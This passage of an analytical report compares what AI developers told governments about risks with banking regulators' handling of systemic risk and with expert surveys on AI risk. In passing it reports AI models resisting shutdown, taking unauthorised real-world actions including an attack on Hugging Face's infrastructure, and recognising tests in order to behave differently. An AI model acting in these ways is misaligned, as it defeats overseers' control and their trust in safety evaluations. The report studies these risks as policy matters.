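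| Concentration of power | Absent | Named, for governments only | Absent, apart from reliance on older government suppliers |

Meta used its submission mostly to defend models that anyone can download, and it opposed export controls on them, according to Platformer's *America crafts an AI action plan*. The word "safety" doesn't appear in Meta's submission. Platformer counted the word once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions, but OpenAI used it three times. Word counts are a crude measure, because a company can warn about biological weapons without using the word "safety".

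Meta had written more about risk a year earlier, when the National Telecommunications and Information Administration asked about the risks and benefits of downloadable models. Meta (2024) replied that it had sometimes held back tools because they were too risky, and it urged officials to agree on standard ways to measure the risks. Either the wording of the 2025 notice or the change of administration could explain the difference.

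The Frontier Model Forum (2025), a non-profit that the developers support, also submitted its own response to the 2025 consultation. It described its work on threats to national security and public safety, such as chemical and biological threats. This focus was much the same as in its members' own submissions, although a joint body could raise an awkward risk without exposing any one member to its rivals' anger.

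### What the developers were already testing for

Developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model becomes too risky. Readers can check these frameworks to see whether a company had considered loss of control before it wrote to the White House.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 addressed deceptive alignment, the danger that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. Google sent its submission about five weeks later. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework at the time tracked "model autonomy", which covers models that could copy themselves out of the company's control or improve themselves. Anthropic's policy had a threshold for models that can automate AI research. Meta's narrower framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons.

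So at least Google and OpenAI knew about loss of control and left it out. In most other cases, no document from outside the consultation shows whether a respondent knew about a risk it didn't mention. The omission didn't hide anything, though, because officials could read the frameworks online. The companies may also have seen no point in repeating them to this administration.

Platformer, whose author disclosed that his boyfriend works at Anthropic, thinks the company deliberately described AI risks in the language of national security so that the administration would listen. This may well have been sensible, but some dangers are easier to describe that way than others. Bioweapons and stolen models are clearly national security matters, whereas an American model that stops obeying its American developer involves no obvious foreign enemy.

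### Before the Senate

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) examines six "Oversight of AI" hearings that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach selected statements from 15 hours of testimony and grouped them by theme. Industry witnesses often expressed three beliefs, which senators repeated: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop its development, and American companies that build it are defending American values.

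Senators sometimes dropped the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at the first hearing that AI might one day help cure cancer, but that current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Altman also told senators his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away. Yet Blumenthal dismissed a pause in development, saying "I don't think it's going to happen", because companies were in a gold rush. A company had raised a catastrophic risk and a senator had understood it, but Leach argues that the belief in inevitability then ruled out a pause as a possible response. This is a real form of industry influence, even though the company did not omit the risk.

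The study can't show how common any of this was, because Leach gives representative examples but no counts. Leach's description of the witnesses as "overwhelmingly" representing the technology industry is also open to question. The paper refers to ten industry representatives among 16 participants, but it lists 21 witnesses. Eight are categorized only as technology industry, and two more, Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, as both industry and academia. Many of the rest were academics or represented the news media.

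The witnesses at the last hearing, in September 2024, had left the industry or studied it closely. They included Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, and William Saunders, a former member of its technical staff. It's a pity that Leach doesn't quote any of them, because former employees have inside knowledge and no employer to protect. Saunders told senators that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed OpenAI's security and stolen its most advanced models. Six months later, OpenAI asked the White House for intelligence about Chinese espionage but didn't mention any weaknesses in its own security.

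### The California bills

Companies reveal more about their priorities when a legislature proposes to act on the risks they have warned about. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required developers of the largest models to plan for catastrophic harm and to be able to shut their models down. OpenAI, Google and Meta objected to it. Anthropic first asked for changes, then told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The governor vetoed the bill.

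OpenAI's main objection was that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government. In 2023, Altman had suggested to the Senate that a federal agency license the most capable models. But in March 2025, OpenAI asked the federal government for a "purely voluntary" partnership that would protect participating companies from state rules on the security of frontier models. It cited SB 1047 as an example of such rules, though the bill had failed six months earlier. So OpenAI publicly accepted that the danger was serious but opposed binding rules at both the state and federal levels.

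In 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a lighter successor to SB 1047 that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks. OpenAI asked the governor to treat companies as compliant if they had signed the EU's Code or a safety agreement with the federal government. By then the companies were arguing about duties and paperwork, and officials can receive a reasonable letter of this kind without learning of any new danger.

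### What staff say, and what investors hear

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years researching how to train AI models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports his view that Anthropic's staff understand the risks but are "locked in a race to get there first". He also wrote that many executives and senior researchers "couch their phrasing in the press to sound sensible" but express fear in private (Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). If he is right, they probably also soften what they tell governments in consultations.

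Coxon is only one witness, but two current Anthropic employees supported parts of the account. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's research on alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), estimated a more than 10% chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade, and said Anthropic doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people). Dwivedi reports in *AI Could ‘Kill All Humans’?* that Hubinger was worried about future systems and rated the risk from existing models as low. Samuel Marks, who leads a team that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tend to be more concerned.

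Anthropic's 2025 submission to the White House doesn't mention extinction or put a probability on any catastrophe. There are good reasons for this. Hubinger's 10% estimate came 18 months later, is one person's judgement, and can't be derived from data. But an official deciding how strictly to regulate would act very differently if a developer's own experts put the risk at 10% rather than one in a million. Officials could have used the notice to request these experts' estimates, but they didn't.

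Anthropic has been much franker with investors. The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that in September 2026 the company was planning to warn them that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and that models might resist being shut down. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the public filing a month later included the warning about existential risk. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) counted 93 pages of risks out of 335. SpaceX's filing had 38 out of more than 250. In its filing, Anthropic also warned investors about loss of control, writing that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale without human intervention".

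One likely reason for the difference is that investors can sue a company for leaving an important risk out of its prospectus, but nobody can sue it for leaving one out of its answer to a request for information. The law doesn't guarantee candour, since a long list of warnings also protects a company from later lawsuits. Events may also have made loss of control much harder to leave out. By September 2026, models that Anthropic and OpenAI were testing internally had taken unauthorised actions in the real world, including an attack on Hugging Face's infrastructure.

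The filing is also an exception to the earlier finding that companies hardly ever warn investors about harm to society, though Anthropic still described that harm as a threat to its business. It told investors that a serious incident involving any frontier AI could hurt the company, even if its own models weren't responsible. Concern about a disaster caused by someone else was one of the reasons to expect such warnings.

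### Are the warnings just good for business?

Some employees' actions are hard to reconcile with the theory, held by some critics, that the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products look powerful and to attract rules that only large firms can afford. Coxon gave up his equity to leave, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Hubinger wrote that his employer is "not clearly on track" to solve the central safety problem, which would be strange marketing. More than 1,300 employees of frontier developers signed a letter in July 2026 that called for tools to slow automated AI development, and it seems unlikely that all of them did so to raise the share price.

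But researchers' sincerity doesn't tell us much about what a company's policy team sends to a government, and those submissions look more suspicious. The dangers that all three companies named in 2025 were ones a foreign state or a criminal might cause, and the remedies included things the companies wanted anyway, such as threat intelligence, faster security clearances and limits on Chinese rivals. A warning about loss of control would instead suggest restricting the developers themselves.

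Anthropic wrote that the government should require developers like itself to test for critical national security risks if there is evidence of them. *Thoughts on America's AI Action Plan*, which Anthropic published after the White House released its plan, still called for standards to make AI development more transparent. These rules would bind Anthropic too, but they would cost it less than they would cost a competitor that doesn't already do this testing, so we can't tell from its requests alone whether it was acting on principle or out of self-interest. Officials can still test whether a model helps with bioweapons without trusting the company that suggested the test.

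Another criticism is that talk of distant catastrophe distracts governments from current harms and leads them to accept voluntary standards that the companies control. Leach argues that the Senate hearings obscured present harms such as discrimination and environmental damage. But in Leach's account, the main distraction was the promise of future benefits. Witnesses and senators treated today's harms as acceptable in exchange for cures and prosperity. Also, two of the six hearings were about journalism and election deepfakes, which were immediate problems.

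The 2025 submissions don't support the distraction theory very well either. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all left out discrimination, but OpenAI and Google said too little about catastrophe for it to have crowded out other risks. They were also the ones that asked for voluntary arrangements, while Anthropic, which said the most about catastrophic danger, was the most open to compulsory testing. Three companies are far too few to establish a pattern, but if warnings of catastrophe were mainly a way to get voluntary standards, one would expect the company that warned the most to be the least open to compulsory testing.

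The theory fits Europe better, where the Code kept the requirement to address catastrophic risks but left discrimination to the companies' judgement. Regulators have limited staff and developers have limited patience for new duties, so one kind of risk can displace another even if nobody intends it. This gives officials a reason to ask about present harms separately, but not to doubt the warnings about future ones.

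### Races, power and the limits of testing

In their submissions, the developers described a race with China and used it to argue for more power stations, better access to data and fewer state laws. None wrote that competition among American companies might lead them all to take risks that none would take alone. Their staff do say this. Marks wrote that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and Coxon described Anthropic in almost the same way.

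This kind of race is a systemic risk in the ordinary sense. Suppose three developers would each like to spend six more months testing a model. If one waits and the others don't, it loses its customers and the world is barely safer, so all three release early. Someone reading any one company's records would find a defensible decision to keep up with its rivals. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic emphasised in the prospectus that it has to keep releasing models to stay competitive. To an investor that is an ordinary business risk, but if Anthropic's rivals are under the same pressure, the result is a race.

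The cost of regulation is a weaker explanation for silence about the race, because a developer that feels trapped in it should welcome a rule that slows everyone equally. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked for something like this in a blog post. Nolan reports that Pachocki called it risky to race towards AI that builds its own successors, and favoured both voluntary steps to slow down and binding rules for all companies. OpenAI hadn't suggested such a rule when the White House asked for policy proposals eighteen months earlier.

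The companies were also selective in how they discussed concentration of power. OpenAI wanted to prevent governments from using AI "to amass power and control their citizens", but didn't discuss what a company might do with the same tools. Anthropic compared future AI to "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", but didn't ask who should be allowed to control it. A company is unlikely to describe itself as a threat to democracy, so officials will probably have to learn about this risk from others.

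Google came close to describing the problem of the hospitals that all rent one model. It warned that the government's older technology suppliers carry "known concentration risks", and recommended that national security agencies use several cloud providers and several AI models. Google sells both, and would gain if agencies stopped relying on its established competitors. Still, it did raise the danger of depending on one supplier, though only for government and not for the private companies that might all come to depend on Google.

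All three developers recommended testing as a way to deal with dangerous models. Testing works less well if a model can tell it is being tested and behaves differently. Coxon told Axios that models can now tell when people are testing them, and that this is "just a daily fact" of working with them. Anthropic has warned investors that models' awareness of monitoring makes their safety harder to assess. The developers may not have known in early 2025 how serious this problem would become. But a government that followed their advice and built its policy around tests would need to hear about it promptly. The consultation closed in March 2025 and gave them no occasion to report it.

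## What does banking regulation show about risks that no single firm can see?

Most of the dangers that AI companies may have left out of their submissions haven't happened, so it's hard to say how much harm an omission does. Banking is an older case, and its outcome is known. Regulators consulted on new rules for banks between 1999 and 2003. A group of academics warned them of a danger that no bank could find in its own accounts, and within a few years there was a financial crisis.

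### Letting banks measure their own risk

A bank mostly lends out other people's money. The owners' share, called capital, absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. In 1988 the Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from rich countries, agreed on a minimum level of capital. The rules required a bank to have $8 million of capital for a $100 million loan to any company, however risky. A bank that wanted more profit from the same capital could therefore lend to riskier companies, which pay more interest.

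The replacement, Basel II, tied capital to measured risk. Under the standard method, banks would rely on credit rating agencies' grades for borrowers. Large banks could use their own risk models instead. For a loan, the bank would estimate how likely the borrower was to default, and a formula would turn the estimate into a capital requirement. This made some sense, because a bank knows its borrowers better than any regulator does. Even Danielsson (2003), a critic of the plan, called matching capital to risk "intuitively appealing".

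Hall's *Basel II* describes the first two rounds of consultation, on a June 1999 proposal and its January 2001 revision. A third round followed in April 2003, and the Committee published the final rules in June 2004. Banks argued mostly about how much capital the formulas would require. They wanted a lower charge for operational risk, easier terms for loans to small businesses, and no capital requirement for losses they already expected and had allowed for. The Committee made concessions on all three.

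Those requests are about the cost of regulation, as the common claim would predict. Somebody other than the banks warned about the stability of the whole system, but no published study seems to have counted how many banks did too, so we can't say that banks missed the danger.

### When every bank sells at once

Daníelsson, Embrechts and colleagues (2001) replied to that year's proposal in *An Academic Response to Basel II*. They objected that banks' models treat risk like the weather, as something that forecasts don't affect. But a bank that forecasts trouble in a market will sell, and its sales help to cause the trouble.

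In an invented example, 20 banks each hold $100 billion of the same kind of bond and have $10 billion of capital. Their risk models set required capital at 8% of the bonds' value. If bond prices fall by 2%, each bank loses $2 billion, which leaves $8 billion of capital against $98 billion of bonds. That is still just enough. But the models estimate risk from recent prices, so the fall raises the requirement to 10%. Now $8 billion of capital supports only $80 billion of bonds, and each bank has to sell $18 billion of them.

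A bank selling alone in this position would find buyers and end up safer. But when all 20 sell, $360 billion of bonds reaches the market at once, and the banks that would normally buy them are selling too. If the price drops another 3% before anyone finds a buyer, each bank's capital shrinks to about $5 billion. That supports about $51 billion of bonds, so each bank now has to sell about $44 billion worth instead of $18 billion. The second fall also feeds into the models, which then require still more capital, and all of this happens with every bank following its model and the rules.

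The spiral depends on the banks being alike. If ten of them had models that averaged over several decades and still required 8%, those ten wouldn't have had to sell after the first fall, and each could have bought another $2 billion of bonds. Daníelsson and colleagues worried most that Basel II would remove this variety by pushing everyone towards similar models. In simulations they cite, a rule of this type stopped the bolder investors from buying when others had to sell. Prices fell further and shocks lasted longer than without the rule.

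By 1998, many banks, hedge funds and companies had borrowed yen cheaply to buy dollar assets. When the dollar weakened that year, they all sold those assets at the same time, and the dollar fell from 131 yen to 112 in two days. In the 1987 stock market crash, investors who had bought protection against falling prices tried to make identical trades, which made the fall worse.

The models mostly relied on a measure called value at risk. At the 99% level that Basel II used, this is the loss that a bank should exceed on only one day in a hundred, or about two and a half trading days a year. It doesn't show how much the bank could lose on those days. As Daníelsson and colleagues point out, two investments can both have a value at risk of $1 million even though one can lose at most $1.1 million and the other as much as $100 million. So a bank could report its figure honestly and still leave out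 the losses that regulators most needed to know about.

Better information wouldn't necessarily have stopped the selling. A bank that understood the spiral perfectly would still have wanted to sell first, because other banks bore most of the damage from its sales. So both causes of omission described earlier apply to banks.

Daníelsson and colleagues favoured giving regulators data on every bank's positions, since a regulator who knows the total can set better rules or step in early. But they warned against routinely publishing the totals, because banks that all read the same figures may act even more alike. This complicates the idea that firms should simply pool what they know. Traders who compare positions might all sell at once, though hospital software vendors who compare the dates of their failures probably do no harm.

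### What the crisis confirmed

Academics sent the Basel Committee this warning in writing in May 2001, so the consultation did identify a systemic risk. The Committee later made some changes to soften the rules' effect in recessions, but it largely went ahead with its plans and kept measured risk at the centre of Basel II.

The 2007–2009 crisis fits much of what the academics wrote. Banks in many countries held similar mortgage investments. Their models, and the rating agencies that Daníelsson and colleagues had called unreliable, understated the chance that many mortgages would default at the same time. When some banks and funds had to sell, prices fell, which forced others to sell.

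Basel II is much harder to blame for this. Many European banks moved to the new rules only in 2007 or 2008, and large American commercial banks were still under the old ones when the crisis began. Wood reports in *Basel II backlash* that officials were calling for a review of the rules before banks had fully adopted them. Much of the panic also came from lenders who refused to renew short-term loans to banks, a different mechanism from the one in the 2001 response.

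The 2004 Basel II rules had a slight connection to the crisis, even though they were hardly in force. Regulators had let banks use their own models for trading losses since the late 1990s, and some American investment banks had adopted a version of Basel II early. But this is mainly evidence about that way of measuring risk, and only weak evidence about the 2004 rules. The crisis supports the academics' claim that similar firms make a crash worse, as the events of 1987 and 1998 already had, but it didn't really test their claim that Basel II would make firms more similar.

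Wood also writes that before the crisis, most criticism of Basel II concerned technical details. If so, very few people used the consultation to ask whether the basic design was safe, though those who did were easy to find.

### Fifty-four replies about AI

British financial regulators have since asked a similar set of firms about AI. The Bank of England wrote the discussion paper *DP5/22* (2022) with the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how financial firms treat customers and markets. The paper contained 19 questions that anyone could answer, including which benefits and risks regulators should prioritise and whether it had missed any challenges.

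The officials had already named the systemic risks. They wrote that firms using similar data and algorithms might end up with similar models and trade as a herd, and that a failure or cyberattack at a shared supplier could hit many firms at once. Respondents read this before they replied, so we can't tell from the replies what companies would have raised unprompted.

The regulators received 54 responses, almost a quarter from industry bodies and a fifth from banks. The Bank of England's *FS2/23* (2023), their summary of the replies, contains a fairly full list of systemic risks. Respondents mentioned bought-in AI models that converge and lead to herding, connections between AI systems, faster market crashes, and deepfakes that destabilise markets. They said widespread dependence on outside suppliers could increase systemic risk. One respondent pointed out that the EU's draft AI Act judged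 risk by the impact on people, and so might not treat algorithmic trading as high-risk even though it could threaten financial stability.

Respondents raised shared models, common suppliers and correlated trading, which counts against the common claim. But the summary doesn't identify respondents, so we can't tell whether a bank, a technology company or an academic raised these risks. It reports that a majority named consumer protection as a priority, but gives no numbers for the systemic risks. The officials report no significant difference of opinion between sectors. Some respondents said AI brought no new challenges to finance, and most thought firms' existing governance was adequate or that firms were already adapting it.

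Some organisations published their own replies. Three are from industry groups: AFME's *Consultation Response DP5/22* (2023), IRSG's *International Regulatory Strategy Group response to BoE / FCA DP5/22* (2023) and a reply from UK Finance (2023), whose answer to the government's AI white paper was mentioned earlier. The other two are from IFoA (2023), a professional body for actuaries, and the Financial Services Consumer Panel (2023), which represents consumers to the Financial Conduct Authority.

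| Respondent | Speaks for | Closest it came to a systemic risk |
|---|---|---|
| UK Finance | Banking and finance firms | AI systems might collude, and "systemic events" might become more likely |
| AFME | Banks and brokers in wholesale markets | Firms often can't see how the AI they buy works |
| IRSG | Financial firms across sectors, through two City of London bodies | Linked AI systems might give results that none would give alone |
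| IFoA | Actuaries | Firms that depend on outside suppliers might use AI they don't understand |
| Financial Services Consumer Panel | Consumers | None; it wrote about harm to consumers |

None of the five warned that many firms might rely on the same model and trade alike. AFME's omission is the most striking because its members do much of this trading. When asked which risks to prioritise, AFME replied that existing regulation would generally cover them, and it had no comment on what the paper had missed.

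UK Finance came closest to describing the shared-model problem. It worried that customers will have less choice if several parties use AI that reaches the same conclusion about the best product, but it didn't connect this to what happens when banks reach the same conclusion about what to sell. On systemic risk, it pointed out that rules for algorithmic trading already existed. It also told officials that their paper "covers the main risks well", which suggests another innocent reason for an omission. Respondents may not repeat a danger that officials have just described to them.

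The actuaries and the consumer panel didn't mention herding either, though both say they speak for the public or for consumers. The panel wrote about bias, manipulation and exclusion, as its job would suggest. Five replies out of 54 are too few to compare industry with everyone else, but these five don't show a gap between the two on this risk. At least one of the other 49 evidently did raise it, so it would be misleading to judge a consultation only by the submissions that are online.

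### A committee that has to look

The main job of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee is to find systemic risks and remove or reduce them. Britain got this committee only after the crisis, when the law that set it up took effect in April 2013, as the Bank's *FPC summary and record July 2026* (2026) notes. The Committee doesn't need a bank to volunteer a systemic risk, because it is responsible for looking for such risks itself.

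In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* (2025), the Committee says that firms using AI can each manage their own risks well and still endanger the system through what they do together. If many lenders use models with the same weakness, they may all misjudge the same borrowers and lend them too much or too cheaply. Trading firms may take similar positions and then react in the same way to a shock. So many firms may rely on a few suppliers that nobody can switch quickly when a supplier fails. The Committee's fourth concern is that AI will help people attack the financial system.

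The Financial Stability Board, which brings together financial authorities from the G20 countries, named much the same dangers in *The Financial Stability Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2024): reliance on a few suppliers, correlated markets, cyberattacks, and poor models and data.

Nearly all of this was already in the 2022 discussion paper or in the replies to it. The Committee mainly added detail, such as an explanation of how one flaw in a common model could distort lending across the country. The consultation seems to have mostly confirmed what officials had already worked out.

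In 2001, Daníelsson and colleagues misjudged the danger from shared suppliers. They opposed making banks hold capital against operational risk because they thought operational losses mostly stay within one bank and "do not spread to other institutions". That was easier to believe when banks ran more of their own computers. These academics saw most clearly how markets could make banks fail together, but they didn't expect technology to have the same effect. Outsiders' views therefore need checking too.

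Since 2025 the Committee has become more worried. In March 2026 it judged that the risks would probably increase, "potentially rapidly", as firms expanded their use of advanced AI, according to the Bank of England's *Record of the Financial Policy Committee meeting on 27 March 2026* (2026). It asked for more work on AI agents in payments and financial markets. The Bank and foreign counterparts were planning to simulate herding, according to Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026). Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports that by November the Committee was examining what happens when many agents respond to similar information or deal with each other across firms.

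Concern about cyberattack has also grown. In July 2026 the Committee found that advances in AI since the previous December had made the financial system more vulnerable, according to UK Finance (2026). A month later Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor and chair of the Financial Stability Board, told the G20 that the risks of the most advanced AI "will not respect national borders" (Fitzgerald, 2026, *New AI models pose risk to global financial system*).

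The Bank has also warned that if the AI boom disappoints, lenders across the financial system could lose money together, even those that use no AI. This danger appears nowhere in its summary of the 54 replies. The Bank expects the big technology companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, around 8% of all bonds from financially sound companies, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The respondents can't fairly be faulted for leaving this out, because they were answering questions about AI in finance in early 2023, before most of this borrowing.

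Having an authority doesn't guarantee action. British regulators have powers over outside suppliers that many financial firms depend on, but only once the Treasury designates a supplier as critical. The Star's *Bank of England says it is testing AI risks to financial system* (2026) reports that the Treasury hadn't designated any by April 2026, and that the chair of Parliament's Treasury Committee complained that the powers were "sitting unused". A minister expected the first decisions that year. The committee also accused the Bank of England of a "wait-and-see" approach to AI, which the Bank denied. Officials had described the supplier problem in their own discussion paper more than three years earlier.

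### How far the comparison goes

General AI policy mostly has no equivalent of the Financial Policy Committee. If a model fails in every hospital at once, a health regulator may look at the hospitals and a product regulator at each vendor, but nobody has a clear duty to measure how much the whole economy depends on one developer. The EU's AI Office probably comes closest, but each safety report it receives covers only one developer's models.

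This makes omissions by companies more serious outside finance. The Bank of England already has people working on herding, even when AFME doesn't mention it. But if a hospital software vendor doesn't mention a supplier it shares with other companies, officials may have lost their only chance to find out.

The wording of the two British consultations may also have affected whether respondents raised systemic risks. Few respondents to the government's white paper did, while the summary of the financial consultation lists several such risks. The officials who ran the financial consultation had a legal reason to care about systemic risks and discussed them in the paper they sent out. But financial firms had also lived through 2008 and might have thought of these risks without prompting.

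Banking is an imperfect guide to AI in other ways. The spiral in the bond example works through prices, so one bank's sale directly harms the next bank. The hospitals in the shared-model case fail together because they use the same faulty model, not because they harm each other, and the damage needn't grow once the developer fixes the model. The evidence from 1987, 1998 and 2008 therefore supports worries about AI trading agents much better than worries about AI in hospitals, for which a failed supplier is the closer comparison.

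Regulators can also measure banks' shared holdings more easily than firms' shared dependence on an AI model. Banks keep accounts in money, so a regulator can add up their holdings of a bond and see that they all own it, but dependence on a model has no such unit. The Financial Policy Committee relies partly on surveys of firms, and the Bank of England reports that about half of respondents to the 2024 survey said they only partly understood the AI they used. An authority for the whole economy would have the same problem with far more firms, many of which have never had to report on their software to a regulator.

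The academics could identify the danger in 2001 because markets had already crashed in this way twice in 14 years. Some emergent risks from AI have no such precedent. An authority responsible for watching the whole system would be well placed to catch the next version of a known problem, but it might be no better than the companies at spotting a new one.

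## What do surveys of experts add, and how far can they be trusted?

An authority that watches for systemic risks also needs to hear about unprecedented dangers. One way is expert elicitation, a structured method for getting probabilities or rankings from specialists when data are scarce. Specialists who answer an anonymous questionnaire don't expose their employers to new rules or lawsuits. They also have to consider every risk on the list, including some they would never have raised with a ministry.

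The fullest such survey on AI is *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, for which Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts in late 2025. It is a Delphi study, in which participants answer the same questions in several anonymous rounds and can revise their answers after reading each other's reasons between rounds.

### Three rounds and 24 risks

Participants needed at least two years' relevant work in AI research, governance or policy, or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. The survey covered the 24 risk categories in MIT's AI Risk Repository, and experts rated only those they said they knew about. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm that could occur over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic, so 10 points on "catastrophic" meant a 10% chance of catastrophe.

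"Substantial" harm meant, for example, 1 to 99 deaths or losses of $1 million to $100 million. "Severe" harm went up to a million deaths or $10 billion, and "catastrophic" harm meant more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including privacy and democratic norms, so a worldwide collapse of democracy also counted as catastrophic.

The first round took place in September 2025. In October and November, the experts saw charts of everyone's ratings and each other's anonymous comments, and could revise their answers. This lets people correct a misreading of a definition or accept a good argument without deferring to whoever is most senior. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed every round.

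Each expert rated severity in two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations add no new measures against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept the description of the second scenario short, so one expert may have pictured companies running a few more tests while another pictured a new law.

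The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals.

| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% (16.9–26.4) | 12% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% (12.0–21.6) | 7% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% (15.1–27.5) | 12% |
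| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% (12.1–24.8) | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% (8.9–18.1) | Between 5% and 10% |

The order means little, because the five averages are almost the same. If the risks were ranked by the experts' estimated chance of catastrophe, AI that pursues its own goals, at about 17%, would replace false information in the top five. Two of the entries also overlap. "Weapons and cyberattacks" covers people who use AI to cause harm, while "dangerous capabilities" covers what AI itself can do, whether or not anyone means harm. An AI system that helps somebody make a bioweapon fits both.

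Two of the five risks concern the industry itself. The experts thought modest measures would more than halve the chance of a catastrophe from competition, but they were less hopeful about concentration of power. One expert called this "perhaps the most stubbornly persistent risk", because the organisations that develop AI are often best placed to capture its benefits.

The experts also rated seven groups on how vulnerable they are to each risk and how responsible they are for dealing with it. Users of AI, and people affected by it without using it, scored 4 or 5 out of 5 for vulnerability on nearly every risk. People affected without using it mostly scored only 2 or 3 for responsibility. Developers of general-purpose models scored 4 or 5 for responsibility on nearly every risk, and governments, regulators and standards bodies scored the same on most.

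This fits the earlier argument that a company has little reason to report harm that falls on others. But the experts rated developers' own vulnerability at 3 or 4, well above zero, because of lawsuits, damaged reputations and regulation, so developers should have some reason to report even harm to the public.

### Would company experts have answered differently?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google told the White House nothing about a race among American developers or companies gaining too much power, so the Delphi ranking can look like a list of what they left out.

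However, some of the difference between the experts' ranking and the companies' submissions must come from the format. The White House asked for policies, while Saeri and colleagues listed 24 dangers and asked people how bad each would be. Companies also rate dangers highly when officials ask them for ratings, as the EU did in its 2020 consultation. Academics, too, seem to raise more dangers in a questionnaire than their institutions do in a submission. About 45% of the Delphi experts who named their type of employer worked at universities, but universities mostly wrote to the White House about research funding and computing power.

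A fairer test would compare how company and university experts answered the same questions. Saeri and colleagues don't report ratings by employer. Their data are online, but even a careful analysis would be unlikely to settle the matter. Of the 227 experts who named their type of employer, nine (4%) worked at frontier AI companies and another 30 at other companies. The average expert rated about eight of the 24 risks, so a typical risk probably had only about three raters from frontier companies. With so few raters, even a large difference of opinion could be due to chance.

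Better evidence comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, or LEAP, which the non-profit Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. *Introducing LEAP* (2025) describes a panel of more than 300 experts who make regular forecasts about AI, including 76 from industry, 76 computer scientists, 68 economists and 119 people in AI policy. The institute compared these groups on every question about the speed of AI progress. Of 408 comparisons, 32 showed a statistically significant difference, and chance alone would produce about 20.

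People in industry therefore seem to expect much the same future as other experts. If so, companies' silence about long-term dangers probably isn't due to their staff thinking AI will remain weak. But these questions were about progress, not harm, and only 20 of the 76 industry respondents worked at one of five leading AI companies.

Dario Amodei, chief executive of one such company, Anthropic, has put the chance that AI goes disastrously wrong at 25%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) contrasts this with the LEAP experts' 2% for an AI-related catastrophe by 2050. The two events aren't exactly the same, but the gap makes it hard to argue that independent experts always see more danger than the industry does.

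### Why the percentages look so high

The Delphi results are alarming if taken literally, but there are several reasons to doubt that the percentages mean what they appear to mean. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030, and no risk fell below 5% even with mitigations. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the team's summary for a wider audience, argues that most established risk management frameworks would treat 10% over five years as intolerable.

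The financial threshold is much easier to reach than the one for deaths. Hurricane Katrina did more than $100 billion of damage in 2005 and killed fewer than 2,000 people. An AI failure with the same financial cost would have counted as a catastrophe, as would one that killed a million people. The team first set the financial threshold at $10 billion but raised it after a trial run, because some of the risks already cause more damage than that every year.

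The questionnaire may also have pushed the numbers up. Psychologists find that people dividing points among a set of boxes tend to put some in each, which pulls their answers towards an even split. An expert with no idea might put 20 points in each of the five boxes and so report a 20% chance of catastrophe. This could help explain why even "exposure to toxic content" got at least 5%.

The published figures are also averages, which a few very worried experts can raise a lot. If nine experts say 1% and the tenth says 80%, the average is 8.9%. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that their experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophes were.

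The ratings may also depend on who gave them. Only 34 experts said they knew about environmental harm and 68 about competition, compared with 163 about AI systems that nobody can explain. People who spend their careers on one danger may know it best, but many of them probably chose it because they already thought it was serious.

When all 272 experts could pick any three risks as their top concerns, overreliance on AI ranked 8th. Among those who rated its severity, it ranked 20th. Perhaps the wider group was thinking of chatbots in the news and the specialists knew better, but the severity scale may also suit some dangers more than others. Saeri and colleagues warn that a catastrophic attack is easier to imagine than a catastrophic version of a gradual social change. In the hospital example, nurses who slowly lose the ability to judge urgency would do harm that is hard to measure in deaths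 and dollars. A survey with this kind of scale may underrate some of the same slow harms that companies leave out.

LEAP offers a rough check on the overall level of risk. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert saw a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage. If such an event happens, the experts thought there was about a one-in-four chance it would come by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about a 16% chance of such an event by 2031.

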